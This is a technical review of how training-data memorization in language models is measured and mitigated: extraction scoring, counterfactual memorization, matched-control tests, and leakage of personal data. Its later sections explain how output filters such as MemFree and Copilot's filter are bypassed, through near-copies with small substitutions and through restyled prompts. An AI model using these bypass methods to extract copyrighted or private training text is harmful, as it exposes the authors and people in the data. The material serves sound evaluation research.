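Cooper and colleagues propose a method that adapts beam search, an old technique for finding probable continuations. With their usual settings and top-40 sampling, it works as follows.

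1. Start from the true prefix and keep the 20 most probable first tokens.
2. Extend each of these 20 beginnings with each of the 40 tokens that the sampling rule allows next, which gives 800 candidates.
3. Compute the exact probability of every candidate, keep the 20 most probable, and repeat until only the last token is missing.
4. After adding the last token, keep all 800 candidates, discard those outside the tolerance, and add up the probabilities of the rest.

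The result is a lower bound on the true value because it is a sum of exact probabilities for some of the near-copies. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. On a *Gatsby* passage whose near-copies had a total probability of about 0.01 in Llama 2 7B, the result was 89 percent of the value the researchers estimated from 10,000 samples.

Keeping only 20 beginnings works because any single copy that reaches the 0.001 threshold must be very probable at almost every step, so it is unlikely to drop out of the search. Over 50 tokens, the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be at least 0.87, and it can depart from the model's first choice at no more than nine positions.

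A second version of the method applies the tolerance during the search and drops any prefix that can no longer lead to a text within it. For Hamming distance, the program only has to count mismatches. For edit distance, it tracks the smallest distance still possible, because a later insertion or deletion can bring two misaligned texts back into line.

If a mitigation spread the probability over thousands of slightly different versions of a passage, the search would keep few of them, and the lower bound would fall more than the real risk did. Drawing many samples for a few dozen passages, before and after the mitigation, would show whether this had happened.

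Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, using 50-token prefixes and suffixes. Each percentage is the share of passages that a given test counted as extracted.

| | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy output | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing five edits more than doubles the greedy exact rate, as does scoring by probability, and doing both roughly quadruples it. These increases do not seem to come from accepting more ordinary text, as often happens with looser tests. When the same tests were run on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after the model's training cutoff, the rates stayed close to zero at every tolerance up to five edits. This kind of control shows how loose a tolerance can be before it counts text that the model could have predicted without having trained on it.

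Chen and Shokri (2026) suggest an even larger gap. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, they estimate that methods relying on greedy decoding and exact matches leave around 90 percent of partially memorized training data unexplored. This figure is not directly comparable with the OLMo rates, because partial memorization is a different criterion from coming within five edits.

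For *The Great Gatsby*, near-verbatim scoring of Llama 2 70B found 1,606 passages that exact probabilistic scoring had missed. In 1,289 of them, the exact suffix had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens ranked below the top 40. Near-copies of the 1,606 passages had an average probability of 0.086, 86 times the threshold, and the highest was 0.863.

The differences are often trivial. In one passage, the model put a space after a dash where the reference edition has none, and this version alone had a probability of 0.777. This may be because the model was trained on several editions of the novel, although Cooper and colleagues leave the causes to later work. Reducing the probability of an exact copy to zero is therefore not enough, because a mitigation could do so by making one token of a passage unlikely while a version with different spacing still comes out in most samples.

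The gap also grew with model size. Near-verbatim scoring added 76 passages for Llama 2 7B and 1,606 for the 70B model. The exact text accounted for 28 percent of a typical extractable passage's near-verbatim probability in the 7B model, compared with 13 percent for passages that became extractable only at 70B.

This pattern is not universal. The exact text's share rose slightly with model size for OLMo 2 on Wikipedia, though it stayed very low, and rose steeply for Pythia on the Enron emails. An evaluator therefore can't estimate the near-verbatim rate by multiplying the exact-match rate by a fixed factor.

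### Content without the wording

A definition that tolerates a few edits still requires the model to follow the original's wording. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study of GPT-2 that distinguished three degrees of plagiarism, which were copying a passage verbatim, paraphrasing its sentences, and reusing its core ideas. They also point out that a copy may infringe copyright even if it isn't verbatim, and cite researchers who argue that only measures that operate on meaning can prevent infringement.

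Paraphrase and borrowed ideas are hard to test for. Embedding similarity is the most convenient measure, but two news reports of the same match can have very similar embeddings even if neither writer saw the other's work. A high score therefore has to be compared with scores for text that the model could not have copied. Ippolito and colleagues call for definitions based on "semantic similarity" between outputs and training data but do not provide one.

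Facts are easier to test for, because the evaluator can ask a question that a document answers and check whether the model's answer is right, instead of giving the model the document's opening and looking for the rest. The test doesn't depend on the document's wording.

The two approaches can give different results. In *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy*, Sander, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) trained language models on invented biographies containing personal details, then trained them to follow instructions, and tried to extract the details in several ways. Better verbatim memorization did not necessarily lead to more leakage in chat. The details were easier to extract from models that were better at working with what they had learned, even when they were smaller. Some kinds of detail also leaked more readily than others. A developer who lowered such a model's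 verbatim rate would not know from this alone whether users could get fewer details by asking.

In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (October 2026), Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues build on this result and measure both kinds of leakage in the same models. They generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 more, each ending with a made-up drug such as "Mabsartinib". They repeated these 100 records between one and 64 times in the training data and trained two open models, Qwen3.5-4B-Base and gpt-oss-20b, with various privacy protection methods.

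For each invented drug, they ran two tests. The verbatim test gave the model the record up to the drug's name. The other gave the patient's name and asked which medication starting with "M" the patient had been prescribed. Both tests measured the perplexity of the drug's name, which is the inverse of the average probability per token. A lower perplexity means the model is more likely to produce the name, and so leaks more.

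Across all the training methods, the two scores were strongly correlated (0.84 for Qwen and 0.85 for gpt-oss), mostly because some methods leaked a lot and others hardly leaked. Among methods with a verbatim perplexity below 100, where leakage was worst, the correlation fell to 0.39 for Qwen and 0.05 for gpt-oss. So if two versions of gpt-oss both leak substantially, the one that completes the records more readily is barely more likely to be the one that answers the questions more readily. The experiments used a single random seed, so the exact correlations may not replicate, but they support Zhao and colleagues' advice to report both scores.

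Sander and colleagues therefore show that the verbatim rate does not always predict what can be recovered by questioning the model, though the two may still be related. A verbatim test can still distinguish a model that has memorized the records from one that has not, but it is much less useful for choosing between two mitigations that both leave some leakage.

Questions can also miss memorization, because the result depends on how the evaluator asks. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted biographies, each containing a long random identifier, into the training data of a family of models built for studying memorization. The models could generate the identifier when the prompt contained all the text before it, and could pick it out from a list of candidates. Given only the person's name, they wrote a generic statement instead, so a tester who tried only the name would have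 wrongly concluded that the identifier was safe.

Whether a model recalls a fact can depend on which name the question uses. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models about 14,672 facts, using different names for the same person or thing. Pythia 12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. It also failed on a footballer's full name but succeeded on his nickname. Changes in spelling or punctuation made little difference, but switching to an alias or abbreviation often changed whether the answer was right. In a preliminary test on another set of questions, Pythia 12B was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7 percent of pairs. If a developer claims to have removed a fact, the evaluator should ask for it under every name the person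 uses.

Later training can also make a fact easier to extract without adding any information about it. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) studied three models, of 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, that had memorized email addresses from the Enron collection. After being rewarded for correct answers to harmless factual questions that contained no personal data, the models revealed more of the Enron addresses. They never produced any of the decoy addresses, which were absent from the training data, so they were recalling addresses rather than inventing plausible ones. Their reasoning ability and refusal rates changed little, so ordinary pre-release checks would not have revealed the problem. The evidence covers only one type of personal data from one company, but it is a good reason to test a mitigation again after the last stage of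 training.

### Where copying ends and ordinary knowledge begins

The further a definition moves away from exact wording, the harder it becomes to tell memorization from knowledge. If a model reproduces 50 unusual tokens in order, it has almost certainly seen them. If it correctly answers that J. M. Coetzee was born in Cape Town, it may have learned this from any of thousands of documents, and removing one of them from the training data would probably change nothing. The answer is therefore not evidence of memorization in the sense of information about a specific text. Recalling the Leeds branch from the invented sentence would be such evidence if only one document mentioned it.

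A correct answer can also be a guess. *Hubble* models trained without the inserted biographies could often infer a person's nationality from the name alone. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found something similar with email addresses. When they wrote their prompts in English instead of the language of the data, the models got slightly more addresses right, and the increase was mainly in Gmail addresses. They suspect that the word "mail" in the English prompts led the models towards "gmail". This kind of leak depends on the prompt and on how common Gmail is, so removing the person's data from the training set would not prevent it.

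A correct guess can still cause harm, because someone who receives a correct address can use it whether the model memorized it or inferred it. But a mitigation against memorization can't remove what the model infers from general patterns, so an evaluator who counts correct guesses as memorization will underrate a mitigation that worked.

The most reliable solution is to test facts that nobody could guess. Zhao and colleagues' invented drugs qualify because each name occurs only in copies of a single record. But the evaluator has to plant such facts before training, which is impossible when auditing a finished model. In that case, the evaluator can include decoys, as in the Enron experiment, or compare the model with one that never saw the documents.

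Suppose a mitigated model reproduces none of 100 private letters, even approximately, but correctly answers 30 of 100 questions about them. If a comparable model that never saw the letters correctly answers 28, there is little evidence that the mitigated model retains anything from them. If the comparable model correctly answers only two, most of the mitigated model's 30 correct answers came from the letters, so the mitigation removed their wording but not their content.

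## Comparing with a model that never saw the text: counterfactual memorization

A model can predict some texts well without having trained on them. Counterfactual memorization takes this ordinary predictability out of the measurement by comparing models trained with a text to models trained without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the formula from Vitaly Feldman, who had devised it for models that sort examples into classes. For a training text *x*,

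mem(*x*) = E<sub>*S* with *x*</sub>[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*)] − E<sub>*S* without *x*</sub>[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*)]

Here *S* is a random subset of the training data, *A* is the training algorithm, and *A*(*S*) is the model it produces from *S*. *M* measures how well that model predicts *x*, and E is the average over many subsets and training runs. For *M*, Zhang and colleagues used per-token accuracy, which is the share of tokens in *x* that the model ranked as most probable when given the true text before them.

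Two invented texts, a common software licence and a medical record that appears once in the training data, show how this differs from the standard prompt test.

| | Licence | Medical record |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of models trained with it | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of models trained without it | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Counterfactual memorization | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 50-token prompt test | Copy | No copy |

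The models make few errors on the licence, all in the year and the copyright holder's name, so they reproduce a 50-token suffix from the standard wording in full. On the record they get two tokens in five wrong, so they can't match 50 in a row. The prompt test therefore flags the licence and misses the record. The counterfactual test does the opposite. Removing one copy of the licence hardly changes the models' predictions when thousands remain, but models that didn't train on the record can predict almost none of it.

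A hospital would want the counterfactual result, but a newspaper whose articles are widely copied might not. If 50 websites carry the same article, a model trained without one copy is still trained on the other 49, so the article gets a low score even if the model can recite it. To measure the article's effect, the evaluator would have to remove all 50 copies together.

### The cost of training without a text

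Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the researchers could score every document using the same 400 models. They rejected training two models that differ in a single document because chance differences between training runs hide the effect of one document, and because every document would need its own pair.

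They did this for three datasets (news articles, general web pages and English Wikipedia), for a total of 1,200 training runs. To check that 400 models per dataset were enough, they split the models into separate groups and compared the document rankings from each group. With 96 models per group, the rankings already agreed closely.

The models had about 112 million parameters. Nobody is likely to repeat the experiment with hundreds of models of the size companies now release, and Zhang and colleagues caution that larger models might memorize in ways theirs did not.

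Unusual text had the highest scores, such as passages in capital letters, tables, and pages that mix languages. News reports of specific events came next. A story about a Texas student whose school suspended him and then reversed the decision scored 0.28, while automatically written reports on stock options scored about 0.04. A low score can mean that models predict the text well without training on it, but some very difficult texts also scored low because the models could not learn them even when they were in the training data.

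Among the roughly 38,000 news documents that had at least one near-copy in the data, those with more near-copies tended to have lower counterfactual memorization (correlation −0.39). In prompt tests, memorization instead rises with the number of copies. A developer who removes duplicates could therefore lower the memorization rate in a prompt test while raising the counterfactual scores of the copies that remain.

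The formula averages over many training runs, so it describes the training procedure rather than any single model. A score of 0.50 for the medical record means only that training on the record makes a large difference on average. A company's released model may have learned the record better or worse than the average.

This makes the measure well suited to judging changes in how a company trains its models. Differential privacy, for instance, limits how much any single example can affect the trained model, so it in effect bounds this difference.

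### What a prompt test assumes

The ideal comparison for a released model is with the same model as it would have been without the text. Nobody can observe that model, so every method has to either estimate its performance or assume a value for it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* argues that the standard prompt test assumes a value, and is therefore an estimate of counterfactual memorization.

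Let *Y* be 1 if the model completes the passage from its true prefix and 0 if it does not. The effect of training on the passage is

*Y*(trained with the passage) − *Y*(trained without it)

The prompt test measures only the first term, the score of a model trained on the text. If the second term, the score of a model that never saw the text, is zero, the two measures agree, and a completed passage is a memorized one. That assumption is safer for long, distinctive prose than for short or simple text. For a list of consecutive numbers or a stock phrase, the second term may also be 1, so the true effect is zero, but the prompt test still gives a positive result.

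The same paper estimates the missing term with less computation by using difference-in-differences, a method from economics. This requires only copies of the model saved at intervals during training and a set of texts that the developer held back from training. Suppose a group of training texts has an average log-likelihood (a score for how well the model predicts them, where higher is better) of −120 just before the model trains on them and −100 afterwards. Over the same period, the score of the held-back texts rises from −121 to −115. The model has improved by 6 points on text it never saw, so the estimated effect of training on the group is 20 − 6 = 14 points.

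This method assumes that the two groups would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither. It gives only a group average, so it can't show whether the model memorized a particular record, but the estimate does apply to a specific model. When applied to the Pythia models, the method showed that larger models memorized more and retained it longer. At the end of the first pass through the data, the models had memorized the most recent texts best, and the effect of training on many earlier texts was no longer detectable.

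### When better learning raises one measure and lowers another

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, applied three measures of memorization to the same training runs. They trained existing models on strings from artificial languages whose grammars they had written, so they knew how common each string was and that no model had been trained on it before. All three measures use the model's loss (prediction error) on a string, but they differ in how low the loss must fall for the string to count as memorized.

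- Recollection-based memorization, the measure closest to a prompt test, uses one fixed threshold for all strings.
- Counterfactual memorization requires the loss to be lower than that of a model trained without the string, at the same point in training.
- Contextual memorization, which Ghosh and colleagues introduced, requires it to be lower than the best loss that the model trained without the string reaches at any point.

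The last two measures differ because a model that trains repeatedly on the same data eventually gets worse at predicting anything else. Suppose the model trained without the string reaches its lowest loss on it, 1.0, after five passes through the data. By the twentieth pass, its loss has risen to 1.5, while the model trained with the string has a loss of 0.6. Both measures divide the gap between the two models' losses by the loss of the model trained without the string.

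Counterfactual score = (1.5 − 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.6

Contextual score = (1.0 − 0.6) / 1.0 = 0.4

The counterfactual score is higher because it also includes the damage that overtraining did to the model trained without the string. The contextual score can never exceed the counterfactual score. Overtraining may also matter for the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose models trained for 60 passes but had begun to overfit after about five.

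The measures gave different orders for which strings a model memorized first. In one experiment with Mistral-7B, an open model, Ghosh and colleagues followed three strings that appeared with different frequencies. With a fixed threshold of 0.2, the most common string counted as memorized after 6 passes, the next after 10 and the rarest after 12. The other two measures reversed this order. The model could learn most of the common string's structure from similar strings, so it had to predict that string very well before the string itself made a difference. The order depended on the language, and the reversal had an exception.

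The three measures also responded differently to more training data. When the training set grew from 16 to 1,024 strings, the models predicted unseen strings better and repeated strings fell below the fixed threshold more often, so recollection-based memorization rose. Contextual and counterfactual memorization fell, because a model trained without a given string now predicted it better.

A mitigation that changes the training data can therefore increase memorization on the prompt test while decreasing it on the counterfactual test, and both results can be correct. If the model now completes someone's text more often, that person benefits little from knowing that it could have done so without training on the text. The evidence for the effect of more data comes from artificial languages, although Ghosh and colleagues also tested English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali and found that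 the measures disagree about when memorization starts.

### Cheaper substitutes

Most evaluators have one finished model and can't retrain it. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, replace the model that never saw the text with the same model given other prompts. A suffix counts as memorized under their definition if it passes two thresholds:

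P(suffix | true prefix) > *m* and P(suffix | true prefix) / P(suffix) > *n*

P(suffix) is the suffix's average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. "United States of America" is fairly likely after many prefixes, so the ratio stays low even when the model completes it correctly. If the suffix is probable only after its own prefix, the ratio is high. For example, "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski", which names the lawyer in the Watergate case, had a low ratio of 3.0, while "Misguided members of the Autonomie Club" had a ratio of 3,358.

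The researchers estimated the average from 5,000 random prefixes. On text from the training data of the OPT models and Meta's first Llama models, they report that 55 to 90 percent of the sequences that passed the first threshold failed the second. The highest figures came from four-token names, many of them well-known people and places, so the 90 percent figure cannot be assumed to hold for 50-token copies. More surprisingly, in a set of 50-token suffixes that each occur together with their prefix only once in the Pile, about 40 percent of the extractable sequences also failed the second threshold.

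To validate the measure, they compared it with counterfactual memorization on 50 Wikipedia passages, using small GPT-2 models retrained once for each passage. The correlation was 0.71, which is decent evidence that the ratio ranks passages in roughly the right order, but no threshold *n* guarantees a known rate of false positives. They set *n* using sequences they considered easy to predict, and they have not adapted the method to models later trained on conversations.

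The ratio also does not compare a text in the training data with one outside it. If the prefix is the numbers from 1 to 50, the suffix that continues from 51 is very probable after it and very improbable after almost any other prefix. The suffix would pass both thresholds even if the model had not been trained on the sequence but could count.

With personal data, the prompt often contains part of the answer. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* measures this overlap as the length of the longest stretch of characters shared by the prompt and the answer, divided by the length of the answer. If a web page lists a fax number as 020 7946 0018 and then the phone number as 020 7946 0019, the fax number supplies 10 of the phone number's 11 digits, an overlap of 0.91. The study counts successes only among prompts with an overlap below a chosen limit.

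It tested the multilingual mGPT models, which have up to 13 billion parameters, on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens that preceded an address in the training data, the largest model completed 527 email addresses, or 1.08 percent. The average overlap was 0.90 for these addresses and 0.50 for the ones it missed. When prompts were limited to those with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell to almost zero. Many of the phone numbers the model completed correctly followed a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two.

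However, low overlap alone can't separate memorization from guessing. A model may have memorized an address that contains its owner's name, and excluding that address for its overlap would hide the memorization. The study's comparison with unseen data is stronger evidence. When the overlap was high, the models also recovered personal data from text outside their training set, and the probabilities they gave to seen and unseen data rose similarly with the overlap.

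The study concludes that memorization of personal data is rarer in practice than earlier work suggested. That conclusion fits the mGPT models, but extending it to other models would be risky. In the Enron experiments on reinforcement learning, models reproduced real addresses and never a decoy, and guessing does not explain that result well.

### Completing text after its removal

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) directly checked the assumption behind the prompt test. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, found 50-token passages whose second half each model completed when given the first, deleted those passages from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch.

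The new model still completed about 40 percent of them.

The result depends on what counts as deleting a passage. In the experiment that produced the 40 percent figure, Liu and colleagues removed only exact copies of the full 50 tokens. When they also removed text that shared a shorter run of tokens with a passage, the share fell to about 1 percent. Many of the passages the model could still complete after the first filter had near-copies or shorter overlapping pieces elsewhere in the data, and others were easy to predict, such as sequences of numbers. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the design with OLMo-2-1B, notes that licences and other boilerplate were especially common among the passages the model completed. Such texts tend to exist in many slightly different versions.

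Liu and colleagues then produced the effect deliberately. They built datasets that contained no copy of a target text, defined as a shared run of *n* tokens, and trained a model on them until it completed the target word for word. One dataset consisted of many pieces of the target, each slightly shorter than *n* tokens. They conclude that no choice of *n* satisfactorily defines what is in the training data.

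Cooper and colleagues argue that results like these are no reason to distrust extraction as evidence of memorization. They say the supposedly removed passages had near-copies in the training data, so the models had still trained on the content. They add that an extraction claim is valid only relative to a baseline of comparable text the model wasn't trained on, and that the failure of one procedure doesn't undermine a properly calibrated one.

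The two papers disagree less about the natural cases than this suggests. Liu and colleagues had themselves identified near-copies as a cause, and they report that completed text and training text mostly coincide. The drop from 40 percent to 1 percent also supports the reply, since most of the effect disappears once the filter removes partial matches. The experiment does refute the claim that a model can complete a passage only if that exact passage is in its data.

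The constructed datasets are harder to dismiss. If a dataset contains a text only in scattered pieces, it may contain no near-copy of the whole, but the information still came from the data. A comparison with ordinary unseen text would correctly suggest that the model had learned something specific, even though the text would officially count as absent. An evaluator is unlikely to encounter such a dataset by accident, but when a developer has a reason to make a text seem absent, searching the training data for copies is not enough.

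### Testing against matched controls

Most evaluators can find text that a finished model has not seen, even if they can't train a model without the text in question. Cooper and colleagues use such text for comparison in a conformal test, which has a known false-positive rate.

1. Choose the passages to test, and collect *N* matched controls, such as Wikipedia articles from after the training cutoff if the tested passages come from earlier ones.
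2. Fix the prompts, the decoding rule, the score and an acceptable false-positive rate *α* before looking at any results. The score can be the probability of the true suffix after its prefix.
3. Score all the controls and rank them from highest to lowest.
4. Multiply *α* by *N* + 1 and round down to get a whole number *K*. The score of the *K*th control in the ranking is the threshold.
5. Score each tested passage in exactly the same way, and claim that the model memorized it only if its score is above the threshold.

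With 999 controls and *α* = 1 percent, *K* is 10, so a passage has to score higher than the tenth-highest control. An unseen passage from the same source as the controls is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1 percent chance of landing in the top ten. With only 50 controls, *K* rounds down to zero and the test can't support any claim at the 1 percent level.

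The guarantee applies to each passage separately. If an evaluator tests 1,000 passages that the model never saw, the test will wrongly flag about ten as memorized at the 1 percent level. The test limits false alarms but, like other prompt tests, can still miss memorized passages.

It also depends on how well the controls match the text being tested. New Wikipedia articles may cover new subjects, which a model predicts less well than older ones, and this would set the threshold too low. For some authors there are no proper controls. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so an evaluator would have to use other mysteries and report the looser match. If some controls were in the training data, their high scores usually set the threshold too high.

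Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its cutoff. They began with greedy decoding and exact matches.

| Length of suffix | Completed passages from the training data | False-positive rate from the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

A report based on training passages alone would overstate memorization considerably at 10 tokens but hardly at all at 50. The 0.04 percent comes from a single control that the model completed, and the researchers found that its text had been in the training data. This supports the usual practice of testing with 50 tokens.

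Longer suffixes can give stronger evidence of memorization even when their rate is low. Cooper and colleagues used probabilities instead of greedy outputs and allowed a false-positive rate of about 0.1 percent at both lengths. After they subtracted the false-positive rate, the share of training passages above the threshold was 2.64 percent for 50-token suffixes and 1.06 percent for 10-token ones. The model sometimes predicts ten tokens of unseen text with near certainty, so very few short suffixes can score high enough to stand out from unseen text.

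In an audit, the evaluator has to score the controls again on the mitigated model, because a mitigation that damages the model's general ability lowers the scores of all text, including text the model was not trained on. With the old threshold, such a model would seem to have lost its memorized passages even if it had only become worse at predicting English.

### Memorized text that nobody could sample

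For a single book, there is no population of passages to draw from, so Cooper and colleagues use a simpler comparison. They score every overlapping 50-token stretch of the book, then do the same for a book by the same author that is too recent for the model to have seen. They remove passages that the newer book quotes from older works and use its highest remaining score as the threshold. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which Llama has almost certainly seen.

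The thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Any 50-token passage with a higher probability was more predictable than every passage in the control book. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. In a fourth book, the thriller *Killer Instinct*, only one passage was above the threshold.

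These percentages are less certain than the Wikipedia results because each relies on one control book, and a different book might have contained a more predictable passage. They hold up fairly well under a stricter standard. Raising the threshold by a factor of 100,000 lowers the figure to 55.6 percent for *The Da Vinci Code* and 46.4 percent for *The Hunger Games*.

A passage needs a probability of at least about 0.00003 to have a 95 percent chance of appearing within 100,000 queries. Only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* reaches that level word for word, or at least 18.7 percent if up to five token edits are allowed. The model has therefore memorized more than half of the novel in passages that repeated sampling from these prompts would not realistically produce.

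Cooper and colleagues' narrower definition of extractable memorization reflects this. For a given extraction procedure, query budget *n* and tolerance *δ*, a passage is extractably memorized if it meets both of these conditions:

1. Its score is above the threshold set by matched controls.
2. The procedure generates it within *n* queries with probability at least 1 − *δ*, whether by sampling or by another decoding method of similar cost.

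The definition has strict requirements for evidence and effort, but it does not specify who writes the prompt. The prompts for the novels were true prefixes, which someone without the book would not have. A passage can therefore be extractable under this definition but only discoverable in the sense used for the GPT-2 and ChatGPT attacks. A report that adopts the new definition should state which prompts it allows.

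A mitigation can also succeed by one condition and fail by the other. Suppose it lowers the probability of a passage from 0.01 to 10⁻⁹, while the threshold from the controls stays at 10⁻²¹. The chance of sampling the passage within 100,000 queries drops from near certainty to about one in 10,000, which is a real improvement for anyone worried about users of the service extracting it. But the passage is still a trillion times more probable than the threshold, so the weights retain information about it that a different prompt or further training might make easier to extract.

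## Output filters and decoding rules

The quickest way to stop a service from reproducing its training data is to change its output without changing the model's weights. An output filter checks finished text before the user sees it, and a decoding rule changes how the program picks each token. Most of these mitigations check only for exact copies in a deployed service's output.

### How MemFree blocks exact copies

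The simplest filter compares each finished output with the training data, discards any match and runs the model again. Ippolito and colleagues call this retroactive censoring and point out two weaknesses. If the model assigns a memorized passage a probability close to 1, every new attempt produces the same passage and the user gets nothing. If an output begins with copied text and then diverges, a check on the whole output finds no match.

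MemFree is a decoding rule that checks the text while the model is writing it. It works with *n*-grams, runs of *n* consecutive tokens, and the experiments set *n* to 10. A program first goes through the training data once and stores its 10-grams. The decoder then repeats four steps for every new token.

1. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
2. The program joins a candidate token to the nine tokens before it, which may include the end of the prompt, and looks up the resulting 10-gram.
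3. If the store contains that 10-gram, the program sets the candidate's probability to zero.
4. The usual decoding rule, greedy or sampling, picks from the tokens that are left.

The Pile is far too large to search quickly at every token, so MemFree keeps the 10-grams in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that can be used to check whether an item was added without storing the item itself. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at zero. Seven hash functions each convert a 10-gram into a position in the row. The program sets the bits at those positions to one when it adds the 10-gram, and checks the same bits when it looks the 10-gram up. If any bit is still zero, the 10-gram was never added. If all seven are one, it probably was, although other entries may have set the same bits.

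The error is therefore one-sided. The filter never misses a 10-gram it holds, but it sometimes blocks one it doesn't hold. For *N* stored 10-grams and a chance *f* of wrongly blocking a new one, the filter needs

*m* = −*N* ln(*f*) / (ln 2)² bits

At *f* = 1 percent, the rate in the experiments, this comes to just under ten bits per 10-gram. Ten thousand lookups took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core, so the check adds almost nothing to generation time.

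By construction, a model running under MemFree can't emit any stored 10-gram, but the guarantee covers only what is stored. Ippolito and colleagues shrank the filter from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6 by keeping only 10-grams that occur at least ten times in the Pile, reasoning that models mostly memorize duplicated text. This left out nearly everything distinctive in a document that appears once, such as a patient's record on a single web page. The omission may matter little for copyright in widely copied text, but it removes the most sensitive privacy cases from the guarantee. A company that could spare 40 gigabytes would have little reason to accept that gap.

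### Near-copies that pass the check

Ippolito and colleagues ran the standard 50-token greedy test on GPT-Neo models of up to 6 billion parameters, using 30,000 Pile passages that include many duplicates. The largest model completed more than 12,000 passages exactly without MemFree and four with it. Those four were missing from the filter because they occur fewer than ten times in the Pile.

On the exact test this is a 3,000-fold reduction. The outputs' similarity to the originals fell much less. Their BLEU scores stayed near 0.6 at every model size, which is below the 0.75 threshold Ippolito and colleagues use for approximate memorization but still means much of the wording was shared. Some outputs remained close copies with a few altered tokens. Many of these, but not all, were lists of numbers.

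An output can satisfy MemFree and still count as a copy under the BLEU threshold its designers used. Suppose the filter holds every 10-gram of a passage, and the prompt is the text just before it. The first new token would complete a stored 10-gram, so MemFree blocks it and the model writes something else. The next nine tokens can be correct, because every 10-gram that ends in one of them contains the altered token. The eleventh would complete a run of ten correct tokens, so it has to change too. A 50-token copy therefore needs only five substitutions, at positions 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41. If each substitute appears nowhere else in the passage, the BLEU score is 0.76, which meets that threshold. In practice, most outputs needed fewer than five changes, with blocked tokens concentrated at the first position and around the tenth.

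These near-copies are predictable because the rule removes the most probable continuation, and the next most probable is often the same text in a slightly different form. Suppose a memorized passage continues with "and", to which the model gives a probability of 0.97, while "&" has 0.02 and everything else shares the last 0.01. MemFree removes "and", which leaves "&" with two thirds of the remaining probability, so both greedy decoding and sampling will usually write "&". The context for the next token then differs from the training text only by that substitution, and the model's weights are unchanged, so the original continuation is again by far the most probable. Ippolito and colleagues found models inserting spelling errors, changing punctuation and spacing, and swapping "and" for "&". Cooper and colleagues measured the same spread of probability over near-verbatim versions of *The Great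 Gatsby*.

In 0.16 percent of samples, turning on MemFree raised the output's similarity to the original by more than 0.1. This is probably because greedy decoding had diverged from the original passage, and blocking a token happened to bring it back.

A shorter *n* would force more frequent changes, but it would also block more ordinary language. Even at ten tokens, the filter blocks some stock sentences and the full names of some laws. Ippolito and colleagues estimated this effect by checking the reference answers of standard benchmarks against the filter. At least one blocked 10-gram appeared in 89 percent of the reference summaries in BillSum, a set of summaries of US legislation, and in 87 percent of those for scientific papers.

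Those figures overstate the problem. The filter blocked only 1.4 percent of the 10-grams in the scientific summaries, and a Bloom filter with its 1 percent error rate would have an 87 percent chance of at least one false match in a text with 200 10-grams, even if the text shared nothing with the Pile. A larger filter would prevent most of these errors. The problem was more serious in Russian text, where the filter blocked 43 percent of 10-grams, because GPT-Neo's vocabulary splits Russian words into many tokens and ten tokens may cover only a few words. All these figures are worst cases because they come from reference answers. The filter would stop a model from writing some of those answers word for word, but a model can often give a correct answer in other words.

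### Copilot's filter in 2022 and since

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, is the best-known product with a filter of this kind. In June 2022 it gained an option to block suggestions that match public code for at least 150 characters, ignoring whitespace, as GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes. The company's help page at the time referred to "matches or near matches", but GitHub kept the exact procedure secret.

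With the filter switched on, Copilot refused to complete a famous function from the source code of the video game *Quake* when Ippolito and colleagues prompted it in the normal way. When they changed the style of the prompt, for example by using another naming convention or comment format, Copilot continued in that style and reproduced the same algorithm, and the filter didn't block it. The filter also missed some copies that nobody had tried to disguise, because Copilot sometimes continued heavily duplicated text from the Pile with changed capitals, small mistakes or different spacing.

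The behavior also occurs with text other than code. The same team gave GPT-3 the openings of 42 open-source licences, and one version of the model continued 30 of them closely enough to count as memorized. When the team typed the openings in lower case, the model still continued 25 of them, also in lower case. GPT-3 had no filter in this test, but a filter that compares exact characters would have missed the lower-case copies. A capable model can recall a text and change its style at the same time, so better models should make restyled copies easier to obtain.

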